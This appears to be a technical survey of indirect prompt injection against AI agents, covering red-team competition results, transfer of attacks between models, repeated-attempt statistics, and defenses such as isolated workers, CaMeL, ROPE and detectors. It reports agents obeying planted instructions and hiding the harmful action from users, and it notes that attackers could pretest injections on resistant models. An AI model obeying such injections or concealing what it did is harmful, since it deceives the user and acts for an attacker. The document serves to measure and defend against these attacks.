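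Unclear requests might make an agent easier to mislead. Some of the text in AgentLAB's shopping attack is written as a clarification of what the user wants. A sentence on a hotel page saying that the guest prefers luxury suites would fill a gap in a request for "somewhere nice", but it would contradict a request with a $150 limit. This is a guess, because none of these studies compares clear and unclear requests with the same injection.

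### Why longer tasks can move the measured rate either way

A longer task can change how many agents read an injection, how many start to follow it and how many finish carrying it out. These changes may add up or cancel out, as three invented cases show.

| Effect of the longer task | Reads | Begins | Finishes | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens more pages and finds the injection more often | 50% → 90% | 20% | 50% | 5% → 9% |
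| The agent runs out of steps during the attack | 90% | 20% | 50% → 25% | 9% → 4.5% |
| The agent is easier to divert but more often loses its way | 90% | 20% → 40% | 50% → 25% | 9% → 9% |

In the last case, the ASR stays the same even though the agent has become twice as likely to start the attacker's task. The change would show in the ASR if the agent were more reliable.

In StakeBench, attacks on shopping agents succeeded less often when the agents started at the homepage, apparently because some agents failed before they reached the injection. In *WebTrap*, attacks succeeded more often in ten-step GitLab tasks than in six-step ones, although the agent probably read the injection in nearly every run.

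Another result from *WebTrap* comes close to the third case. When the injection did not name the user's task, the agent began the attack in 8 of 24 GitLab runs at six steps and 21 at ten, but it finished the attack in only 6 and 8 runs, respectively. If we counted only completed attacks, length would seem to make little difference to this injection.

The limit on an agent's steps can also change the result. If an agent may take only fifteen steps and must finish the user's task, a ten-step task leaves five steps for the attack, while a six-step task leaves nine. An attack that needs seven extra steps could then fit within the limit only during the shorter task. With a limit of a hundred steps, it could fit during either.

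## Red-teaming results from single and repeated attempts

Many studies test agents with fixed injections, which a developer may already have used in training. *Red-teaming* is a harder test, in which people or programs try to make a system fail and change their approach when an attempt doesn't work. Its results are the best available estimates of how susceptible strong models are, although they depend heavily on who is attacking.

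### A competition that required concealment

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, by Mateusz Dziemian and colleagues, describes a three-week public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent was already partway through a harmless task, and the participant could insert text in one place, such as the body of a marketing email. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew which harmful action the agent had to take. In one scenario, the user asked for urgent emails, and the injection had to make the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read.

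In most scenarios, the agent also had to hide what it had done. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model then scored how well the agent's final reply concealed it. In the email scenario, the agent had to leave the deadline out of its summary and not mention the injection. The researchers added this rule because users usually see only the final reply.

The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates understate susceptibility because the concealment rule excludes cases where the agent obeys openly. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and passed the concealment check in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5%. Opus 4.5 passed the check in only 24% of the attempts where it took the harmful action, which implies that it took that action in roughly 2% of all attempts. The 16% and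 2% figures may themselves be slightly low, because participants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging and had little reason to submit one in which the agent revealed the attack.

The ASR also varied by type of agent. It was 4.8% for agents that called tools such as email and shopping services, 3.1% for those that operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks, and 2.5% for programming agents. Gemini's ASR in computer use was 16.2%.

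More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, the correlation between ASR and scores on a difficult science test was weak and could easily be chance ($r = -0.31$, $p = 0.3$). But within the Claude family, the larger models had lower ASRs.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. These rates are much higher than the competition's because every attack in the sample had already worked on at least one model.

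Attacks transferred much better from resistant models to vulnerable ones than the other way around. The 44 sampled attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. Someone planting an injection on a public page usually doesn't know which model will read it, so testing it first on the most resistant model would be a sensible strategy.

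Some attacks also carried over between scenarios. One participant's template, which presented the conversation as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

An attack that had worked once often worked again. For the Claude and GPT models, rerunning a successful attack on the same model worked at least half the time, whereas a typical new attempt on Opus 4.5 had a 0.5% chance of success. Success on these models therefore depends far more on the wording and the scenario than on random variation between runs.

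### Results for newer models

Gray Swan has turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark that developers use to test new releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results for 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a nearly identical set of 1,810. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios.

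| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

The Gemini figure comes from Anthropic's card, which gives rates between 24% and 53% for most of the other companies' models. All these results date from early September. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists later updates to the GPT-6 models.

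Scores from different versions of the benchmark can't be reliably compared. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for it after 15 attempts, while the September card reported 4.8%. The rate for Claude Fable 5 rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks between the two reports, so the increases probably reflect a harder test.

OpenAI's internal tests show a larger improvement than the outside benchmark. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of injections, up from 96.23%, so the ASR fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If the benchmark's 15 attempts were independent, its rates would correspond to 2.1% per attempt for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.6% for Astra, only a 3.5-fold improvement. One possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train its models and to run the internal tests.

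Attacks in outside material still succeed more often than users' attempts to override the developer's rules. Astra resisted those attempts by users 99.99% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for GPT-5.6.

### The same model against a stronger attacker

Anthropic also tests its models with attacks designed for particular settings. For programming and computer use, it uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that gets 200 attempts at each scenario. For browsers, it uses attacks from professional red-teamers, with 10 attempts in each of 110 environments. The table gives the ASR per attempt for models that reason before acting, without the extra screening for injections that Anthropic uses in its products.

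| Setting | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 2.64% | 2.09% | 0.28% |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.18% | 2.25% |
| Programming, earlier version of Shade | 9.26% | 2.68% | 0.3% |
| Programming, stronger version of Shade | 56.87% | 90.93% | 19.47% |

The last two rows cover the same 40 programming scenarios. Gray Swan trained the stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and the success rate on Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. The success rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model. Anthropic points out that both versions trained on the test scenarios, an advantage a real attacker would rarely have.

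The ranking of settings also depends on the attacker. Attacks on programming agents had the lowest success rate in the public competition but the highest here. The browser attacks may understate the risk for newer models, because the red-teamers developed them against the older Claude Opus 4.7 and did not adapt them to the newer models.

The figures for Fable 5.1 include answers from an older model, which responds when a safety filter for cybersecurity or biology blocks a request. In the test with the earlier version of Shade, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests in that test and 2,826 in the test with the stronger version, and it obeyed no injections in either. The high programming rates therefore reflect Opus 4.8's behavior, although a user of Fable 5.1 would still face the risk. Fable 5.1 may be much more resistant than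 those rates suggest, but it answered only the requests that the filter let through, which were not a random sample.

### What a curve over repeated attempts measures

Developers often report how an attacker's success rate grows with the number of attempts. They give the attacker several attempts at each scenario and count the scenario as compromised if any attempt works. They then plot the share of scenarios compromised after, for example, 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The first point is the average success rate of a single attempt, and later points show how much an attacker gains by persisting.

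If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, the formula for at least one success would give

$$1 - 0.92^{10} \approx 57\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 99.98\%$$

Real curves flatten much sooner than they would if attempts were independent. The Claude Opus 4.5 rates given earlier (4.7%, 33.6% and 63% after 1, 10 and 100 attempts) are slightly below the rate expected under independence at 10 attempts, but far below it at 100.

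A simple mixture reproduces this curve almost exactly. Suppose that attacks never work in 37% of the scenarios, and that each attempt in the other 63% has an independent 7.5% chance. The share compromised after $k$ attempts is then

$$0.63 \times (1 - 0.925^k)$$

which gives 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Three points can't establish that scenarios divide so neatly, but they do rule out the same independent chance everywhere.

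An earlier result for Claude Opus 4.6 shows an even larger shortfall. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the model during computer use succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and had compromised 78.6% of scenarios by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach that level.

Anthropic's September results allow the same check, because the card gives both the success rate per attempt and the number of scenarios with at least one success.

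| Test | Model | ASR per attempt | Scenarios expected if independent | Scenarios compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, 10 attempts each | Fable 5 | 6.04% | 51 of 110 | 18 |
| Browser, 10 attempts each | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 26 of 110 | 10 |
| Programming, 200 attempts each | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 40 of 40 | 27 |
| Programming, 200 attempts each | Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 18 of 40 | 7 |
| Computer use, 200 attempts each | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 4 of 14 | 1 |

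(The programming rows use the earlier version of Shade.)

In every row, successes cluster in fewer scenarios than they would if attempts were independent. All 29 successful browser attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred in ten environments, where 29% of attempts succeeded. The other 1,000 attempts, in 100 environments, all failed. The average success rate of 2.64% doesn't describe either group well.

The clustering has at least two possible explanations. Some scenarios may be easier to attack, perhaps because the harmful action resembles the user's task. An attacker may also try similar wordings within a scenario, so those attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Counts of compromised scenarios can't distinguish between these explanations.

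When success rates are very low, it is hard to tell whether repeated attempts are correlated. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Fable 5.1's rates of 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% after 1, 10 and 15 attempts are almost what independent attempts would produce. But these rates are based on five successes in about 7,100 runs. If all five had occurred in the same scenario, the rate after 15 attempts would still have been about 0.9%.

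Dziemian and colleagues instead plot the total number of successful attacks on each model against the number of attempts. The line is nearly straight for every model, which shows that participants kept finding new successful attacks at a fairly steady rate. This does not show that attempts were independent, because the expected total grows in a straight line however the successes are distributed. The roughly 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 compromised only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. If the attempts had been independent and spread evenly across scenarios, they would have compromised about 30, but participants could choose which scenarios to concentrate on.

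### Why 100 attempts are not 100 pages

The risk from opening 100 web pages is far lower than a curve over 100 red-team attempts would suggest, unless someone has targeted the pages the agent reads. The main reason is that every red-team attempt contains an injection, while Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one web page in 124,000. At that rate, an agent would have to read about 12 million random pages to encounter 100 injections.

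Red-team rates also overstate how often attacks on ordinary pages would succeed, because red-teamers know more than most attackers. Participants in the competition saw the agent's conversation and could revise a failed attack, while someone who plants an instruction in a hotel review sees neither the user's request nor the agent's response. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. Anthropic adds that repeated attempts on a real system increase the chance of detection.

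But a careful attacker can test many wordings privately on the same public model and post only the one that worked best. The agent would then encounter a single injection, chosen from perhaps hundreds. Its chance of success could be closer to the rerun rate of at least 50% than to the 0.5% for an average attempt on Opus 4.5, although it might work less well if the real user's task differed from the one used in testing.

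Correlation can also make the curve too low. A hundred attempts at one scenario share a task and a target, while injections by a hundred unrelated attackers vary more, so they are more likely to include one that works. An agent browsing many sites could therefore face a higher risk than the curve suggests, for the same average susceptibility and number of injections read. The difference is smaller when attackers copy each other's injections.

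The competition's rules for counting a success also make the measured rate lower than the chance that an injection causes harm at some point in a long session. An attack usually counts as failed if the agent mentions the injection in its reply, even if the agent has already obeyed it and sent an email. The agent also gets only one turn, so an injection that takes effect later doesn't count.

The last difference has a less clear effect on the estimate. In the tests, each new attempt starts from the same conversation, without the earlier failures. In a real session, earlier injections usually remain in the context, where they might make the agent more suspicious or combine with later ones. The context also grows, but none of these tests measures how the success rate changes with its length.

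For the thirty-page hotel session, a rough calculation using the competition's rates of 0.5% to 8.5% puts the risk between one in 830,000 and one in 49,000 if the pages are random. If one of the pages is certain to carry an injection aimed at hotel bookings, the risk is between one in 200 and one in 12. That certainty raises the risk by a factor of about 4,000, while the choice of model changes it by a factor of 17.

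## Tests of defenses that limit or screen what the agent reads

A user who can't switch to a more resistant model can still change what the agent reads or what it can do afterwards. Each defense lowers a different part of the session risk.

| Defense | What it lowers | In the hotel session |
|---|---|---|
| Reading less | The number of pages $n$, or the share $r$ with injections | Open ten pages instead of thirty, or skip forum threads |
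| Deleting or summarizing old pages | The time an injection has to take effect, and so $s$ | Note the price, then delete the page |
| Keeping pages out of the main context | $s$ | Have a separate model read each page and return the price |
| Restricting actions | $s$, by blocking the attacker's final step | Refuse to pay an account the user never mentioned |
| Screening each page | The share of injections that reach the model | Discard any page that a detector flags |

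Researchers have mostly tested these defenses on tasks with a handful of tool calls. Evidence that they still work after the agent has read thirty pages is much harder to find.

### Reading fewer pages, or less of each one

Halving the number of pages the agent reads roughly halves the session risk only if every page is equally risky. In the earlier example with a popular thread, the session risk was about 1.26%. Skipping 15 of the 29 ordinary pages would lower it only to 1.23%, while skipping the thread would lower it to 0.06%.

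A list of approved sites could reduce the agent's exposure to malicious instructions if the list left out pages where strangers can post. But that would exclude most hotel sites with guest reviews, so the user might lose the information the agent was looking for.

The closest evidence comes from tool filters, which limit the agent to a list of approved tools. *AgentSentry* (2026) reports that one such filter stopped every attack on Qwen3-Max but cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 86% to 6%. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool filter on GPT-4o-mini lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 31% to 8% and reduced task completion by only two points. *AgentSentry* attributes the loss it found to rigid lists cutting off legitimate tasks with several steps. If so, strict lists would probably reduce task completion more in longer sessions,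 where the agent is more likely to need a tool that nobody foresaw.

An agent can also read less of each page. In *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025), a smaller model picks out the lines relevant to the user's goal, and the agent sees only those. This removed more than half of the text on average. The agent completed 54% of a set of routine office tasks without trimming and between 44% and 53% with it, depending on which model did the trimming. A version adapted for security made banner and pop-up attacks much less successful.

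Like MINE, this kind of filter can remove a pop-up, which usually has nothing to do with the task, more easily than a planted hotel review. The smaller model trims one page at a time, so there is no obvious reason it would do worse on any given page in a longer session, but each new page is another chance for it to let an injection through.

### Deleting and summarizing old pages

Deleting a page helps only if the agent hasn't already obeyed an injection on it. In the tests in *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026), GPT-4o-mini usually carried out an injection at the next step and never took more than two steps. Deleting pages after five steps would have prevented none of those attacks. DeepSeek sometimes finished the user's task first and acted on the injection as many as twelve steps after reading it, so deletion could have helped there.

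Wang also tested whether an injection survives in a summary, by having one agent read a web page and save a summary for a second agent. The injection reached none of the 40 summaries by two Claude models, 3 of 20 by GPT-5-mini, and all 8 by GPT-4o-mini. These were short tasks with undisguised injections, so Claude's result may not hold for subtler injections.

*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested a programming agent in sessions of up to about 908,000 tokens, and planted text appeared in the agent's summary at every length tested. An agent given the summary acted on the text in all 10 runs with up to 26,000 tokens, but in only 4 of 10 with 112,000 or more. A fuller context seems to have made the planted text less influential without keeping it out of the summary.

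In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) added harmless tool results before or after one that contained an attacker's account number. With Claude Code's standard summarization instructions, the share of summaries that kept the number stayed about the same or rose as the session grew. The summary kept the number in 19 of 20 live Claude Code sessions that ran long enough to trigger automatic compaction.

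A summary can mention an injection without making the agent obey it. In those live sessions, Claude recorded the injected text as an instruction it had declined. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 also marked the injection as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it.

The same models rarely marked false *data*. In one test, the user gave the agent a landlord's bank account details and asked what a notice said. The notice came from the attacker and listed a different account, but it contained no instruction. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent.

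Fei and colleagues tested Progent, a defense that derives a list of permitted actions from the user's request. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded, Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, inserted the summary of the conversation as if it were a message from the user. Progent permitted a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%) when it read such a summary, and never when it read only the user's own words. When permissions were based on the summary, an agent using GPT-5.4-mini sent the money in 33 of 80 runs.

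Fei and colleagues propose storing the user's messages unchanged and deriving permissions only from those, while the agent continues to work from the summary. With this protection, no attacker's action succeeded in 40 attacked runs. When the software labeled the summary as a tool result, the agent completed 19 of the user's tasks with the protection and 18 without it. It completed 27 with the full conversation, so most of the drop in completed tasks seems to come from summarizing. The tests replayed short AgentDojo tasks, and the researchers list long sessions among the settings they still need to measure.

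### Separate workers that return only requested fields

Wen and colleagues built AgentSys, a system in which the main agent never sees a web page. When the agent calls a tool, it specifies the fields it needs, such as a hotel's name as text and its price as a number. It does this before the page arrives, so nothing on the page can influence the choice.

A short-lived *worker*, a separate run of the model with its own context, then reads the page. It doesn't receive the user's request or the earlier conversation. It fills in the fields and returns them as JSON, a standard format for structured data, and the software discards the rest. At 100 tokens per result, thirty hotel pages would add 3,000 tokens to the main context instead of 75,000.

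A worker can call further tools if it needs more information. If a call would change something, for example by sending an email, a *validator* must approve it. The validator is another language model that sees only the user's request and the list of calls, not the page. If it refuses, a *sanitizer* deletes sentences that look like instructions and the worker starts again.

Wen and colleagues tested the parts separately on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini.

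| Version | ASR | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 30.7% | 63.5% | 48.3% |
| Validator and sanitizer, no workers | 8.6% | 62.5% | 50.2% |
| Workers only | 2.2% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Full AgentSys | 0.8% | 64.4% | 52.9% |

Separate workers provided most of the protection, and the other parts of the system restored the task completion that had been lost. The full system used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

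The risk still accumulates, because a worker reads every page in full. If each injection had an independent 0.8% chance of success, about 87 injections would give an even chance of at least one success, whereas two would be enough without the defense.

An automated attacker that revised its injections raised the attack success rate to 2.1% overall and 6.9% in the banking tasks. Injections can get through text fields, since a "hotel name" can contain a whole sentence. The check on returned data also seems looser than the paper's term "schema-validated" suggests, because the main agent accepts any object that parses as JSON. A worker could apparently add fields that nobody requested.

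No attack on AgentSys succeeded in tasks with four or more tool calls. This is encouraging, but four calls fall far short of reading thirty pages. The paper reports completion rates of 39.8% for tasks with up to three calls and 24.6% for longer ones. These add up to the overall rate of 64.4%, so they must be shares of all tasks, not success rates within each group. Compared with the undefended agent, AgentSys completed about 29% more of the longer tasks and about 10% fewer of the shorter ones.

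Wen and colleagues also argue that injections are more dangerous when they stay in the context for longer. In undefended runs with four tool calls, injections in the first result succeeded 61% of the time, and those in the fourth never did. But the agent makes no more calls after the fourth result, so an attack that needs another call could not have succeeded. A successful attack also adds calls of its own, which affects how runs are grouped by length.

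### Rules about where a value came from

CaMeL fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how a planning model turns the user's request into a Python program, and a second model processes the untrusted text but can't change the program. For the hotel task, the program might fetch thirty pages, have the second model extract a price from each, and book the cheapest room. An injected review might make the second model return a wrong price, but it couldn't add an email step to the program. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the software that runs the program also tracks where each value came from and checks it against security rules before every tool call.

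No attack succeeded against CaMeL in the AgentDojo test by Wen and colleagues, but the agent completed only 30% of tasks when not under attack, compared with 64% for the undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes a much smaller drop in completed tasks. The drop in the AgentDojo test may be large because GPT-4o-mini is too weak to write good programs, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the drop will shrink as models improve at planning and writing code. Compaction weakened CaMeL slightly, with 3 of 36 attacks succeeding after Fei and colleagues had a model summarize the conversation.

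*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense that leaves the agent free to change its plan. In one of the paper's examples, Lily has emailed the user a link to a shared document, and the user asks the agent to download the document, summarize it and email the summary to Lily. The document could contain an injection that tells the agent to send the summary to a different address.

1. Before any task begins, a model lists the details of each tool call that an attacker could misuse, such as an email's recipient, and gives each one a default rule. People then review the list.
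2. When the request arrives, another model reads it before the agent opens anything. It names Lily as a source, so the recipient's address may come from the user's request or from Lily.
3. The agent opens the mailbox, and ordinary software labels each email with its verified sender. An attacker can write "From Lily" in a message but can't obtain her label.
4. The agent reads the document. The software can't verify who wrote each part of it, so no address found only there is acceptable.
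5. The agent tries to send the summary. The software checks whether the recipient's address appears in full in an accepted source. It allows Lily's address and blocks the attacker's.

In symbols, the software allows a call at step $t$ only if

$$v_p \in A_t(p) \quad \text{for every sensitive detail } p$$

where $v_p$ is the proposed value and $A_t(p)$ is the set of values the rule accepts at that point. No language model makes this final check, so rewording the injection can't change the decision about a given address.

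The rule stays fixed during the task, but the set of accepted values, $A_t(p)$, can grow as the agent reads more from accepted sources. A longer session could therefore give an attacker more values to misuse. For example, if the user has named ten colleagues, an injection might still get the agent to email the wrong one.

Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on about 250 of the AgentLAB attacks that spread their instructions over several tool results. Without a defense, these attacks succeeded 71% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 70% against Qwen3-235B and 29% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. With ROPE, none succeeded against any of the three models, and the agents completed 41% to 47% of the user's tasks under attack.

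No attack succeeded in the 250 cases, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. The researchers reused AgentLAB's published attacks, which were not adapted to ROPE. In a separate test, injections optimized against ROPE also had little effect. The zero result is good evidence that spreading an attack over several steps doesn't defeat the rules, though it doesn't show what happens after hours of harmless reading.

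The drop in completed tasks is clearer on AgentDyn, a set of tasks that require the agent to revise its plan as it works. Without an attack, GPT-4o-mini completed 37% of these tasks with ROPE and 47% with no defense. With CaMeL, none of the four models tested completed any. ROPE lowered the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o-mini from 50% to 0.3%.

ROPE's rules make some refusals unavoidable. One user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the company's account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE blocked the payment even though there was no attack, because it could not distinguish the real number from a forged one.

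### Harm that requires no forbidden action

Across all their tests with standard injections, Ma and colleagues found 51 attacks that succeeded despite ROPE. In 23, the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its reply, so there was no tool call to block. In another 21, the agent sent harmful text, such as a phishing link, to a recipient the rules allowed. In the remaining 7, the user had let the agent take a sensitive detail from text that an attacker could edit.

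False information can do the same kind of damage. If a fake review says that a quiet hotel is next to a building site, an AgentSys worker can return "noisy" in the correct field. CaMeL's program can then compare the hotels correctly and still choose the wrong one. The user asked for a booking, so neither system has a reason to block it.

Fei and colleagues prove a limit on how well any system that sees only text can separate genuine records from forged ones. Let $p_L$ be the probability that the system permits an action based on a genuine record, and $p_A$ the probability for a forged one. Then

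$$p_L - p_A \le \text{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

where $P_L$ and $P_A$ describe the text the system sees in the two cases. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If it is 0.1, a system that accepts 95% of genuine records must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the attacker imitates genuine records perfectly, it is zero and the system accepts both equally often.

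A sender's verified identity is information that the text itself doesn't contain, so ROPE can do better than this limit when the user names a trustworthy source. This helps little with hotel reviews, which come from hundreds of strangers.

### False alarms that accumulate

A detector that screens each page will also flag some harmless ones. By the same formula as for session risk, if it wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean pages, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ of them is

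$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

| False alarms per page | 30 pages | 50 pages | 350 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 5% | 30% |
| 1% | 26% | 39% | 97% |
| 5% | 79% | 92% | Nearly 100% |

The last column is roughly the number of average web pages that fit in the largest current context windows. False alarms probably cluster on similar pages, which would lower these figures somewhat.

Nearly all alarms would also be false on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on one page in 124,000. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean pages would raise about 1,240 false alarms for every real injection, even if it missed none.

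*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measures how false alarms accumulate over a task, using AgentDojo with no attacks present. The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of tool outputs and would have stopped 69.1% of tasks. Wolf Defender flagged 0.9% and would have stopped 3.1%. If errors are independent, both results are consistent with about three and a half outputs per task. Under the same assumption, even Wolf Defender would stop about 36% of tasks with 50 outputs each.

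ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails. A developer relying on those figures would badly underestimate how often the detector would interrupt an agent that also reads output from databases and other tools.

After an alarm, the software can skip the flagged page, which removes one hotel from the user's comparison, or stop the task, in which case the user loses the whole comparison.

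Software can instead check the agent's consequential actions, which are usually far fewer than the pages it reads. The hotel session has thirty pages but only one booking. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) tests an audit of this kind on long runs of Claude Code and Codex. Using Claude Sonnet 5, the audit interrupted 5% to 7% of the harmless runs that contained an outside action or a lasting change, compared with 21% to 63% for other methods. It also withheld the finished result in 8% to 14% of harmless runs. Both kinds of false alarm were more common when the audit used GPT-5.5, at 11% to 16% for interruptions and 21% to 38% for withheld results. These rates are for whole runs, so they already include the accumulation of false alarms within a run, but they can't show how that accumulation grows with the run's length.

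### Malicious code in very large files

Longer inputs can also make a detector miss more malicious content. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports the company's test of seven models on 100 scripts it knew to be malicious or abusive. The models detected nearly 100% of the scripts smaller than 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those larger than 3 megabytes.

Cloudflare attributes the drop to harmless library code, which either pushed the malicious part out of the model's context or diluted it. The experiment can't separate these explanations for the largest files. The models' input limits ranged from 376 kilobytes to 2.8 megabytes, so none could have received a file of more than 3 megabytes in full. Some models may have missed the malicious code because the researchers had cut it out.

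The models also had to recognize harmful code, which is a different task from recognizing an instruction aimed at an agent. Cloudflare did add such instructions, as comments that falsely described the script as safe. Average detection fell from 67% to 53% when these comments made up less than 1% of a file, but rose to 99% when they made up more than 25%.

This could mean a brief false claim is more persuasive than a repeated one. But the same few comments make up a smaller share of a larger file, and the models did worse on large files anyway. A test could separate the two effects by putting the same malicious code and comments into files of several sizes, all small enough for the model to read in full.
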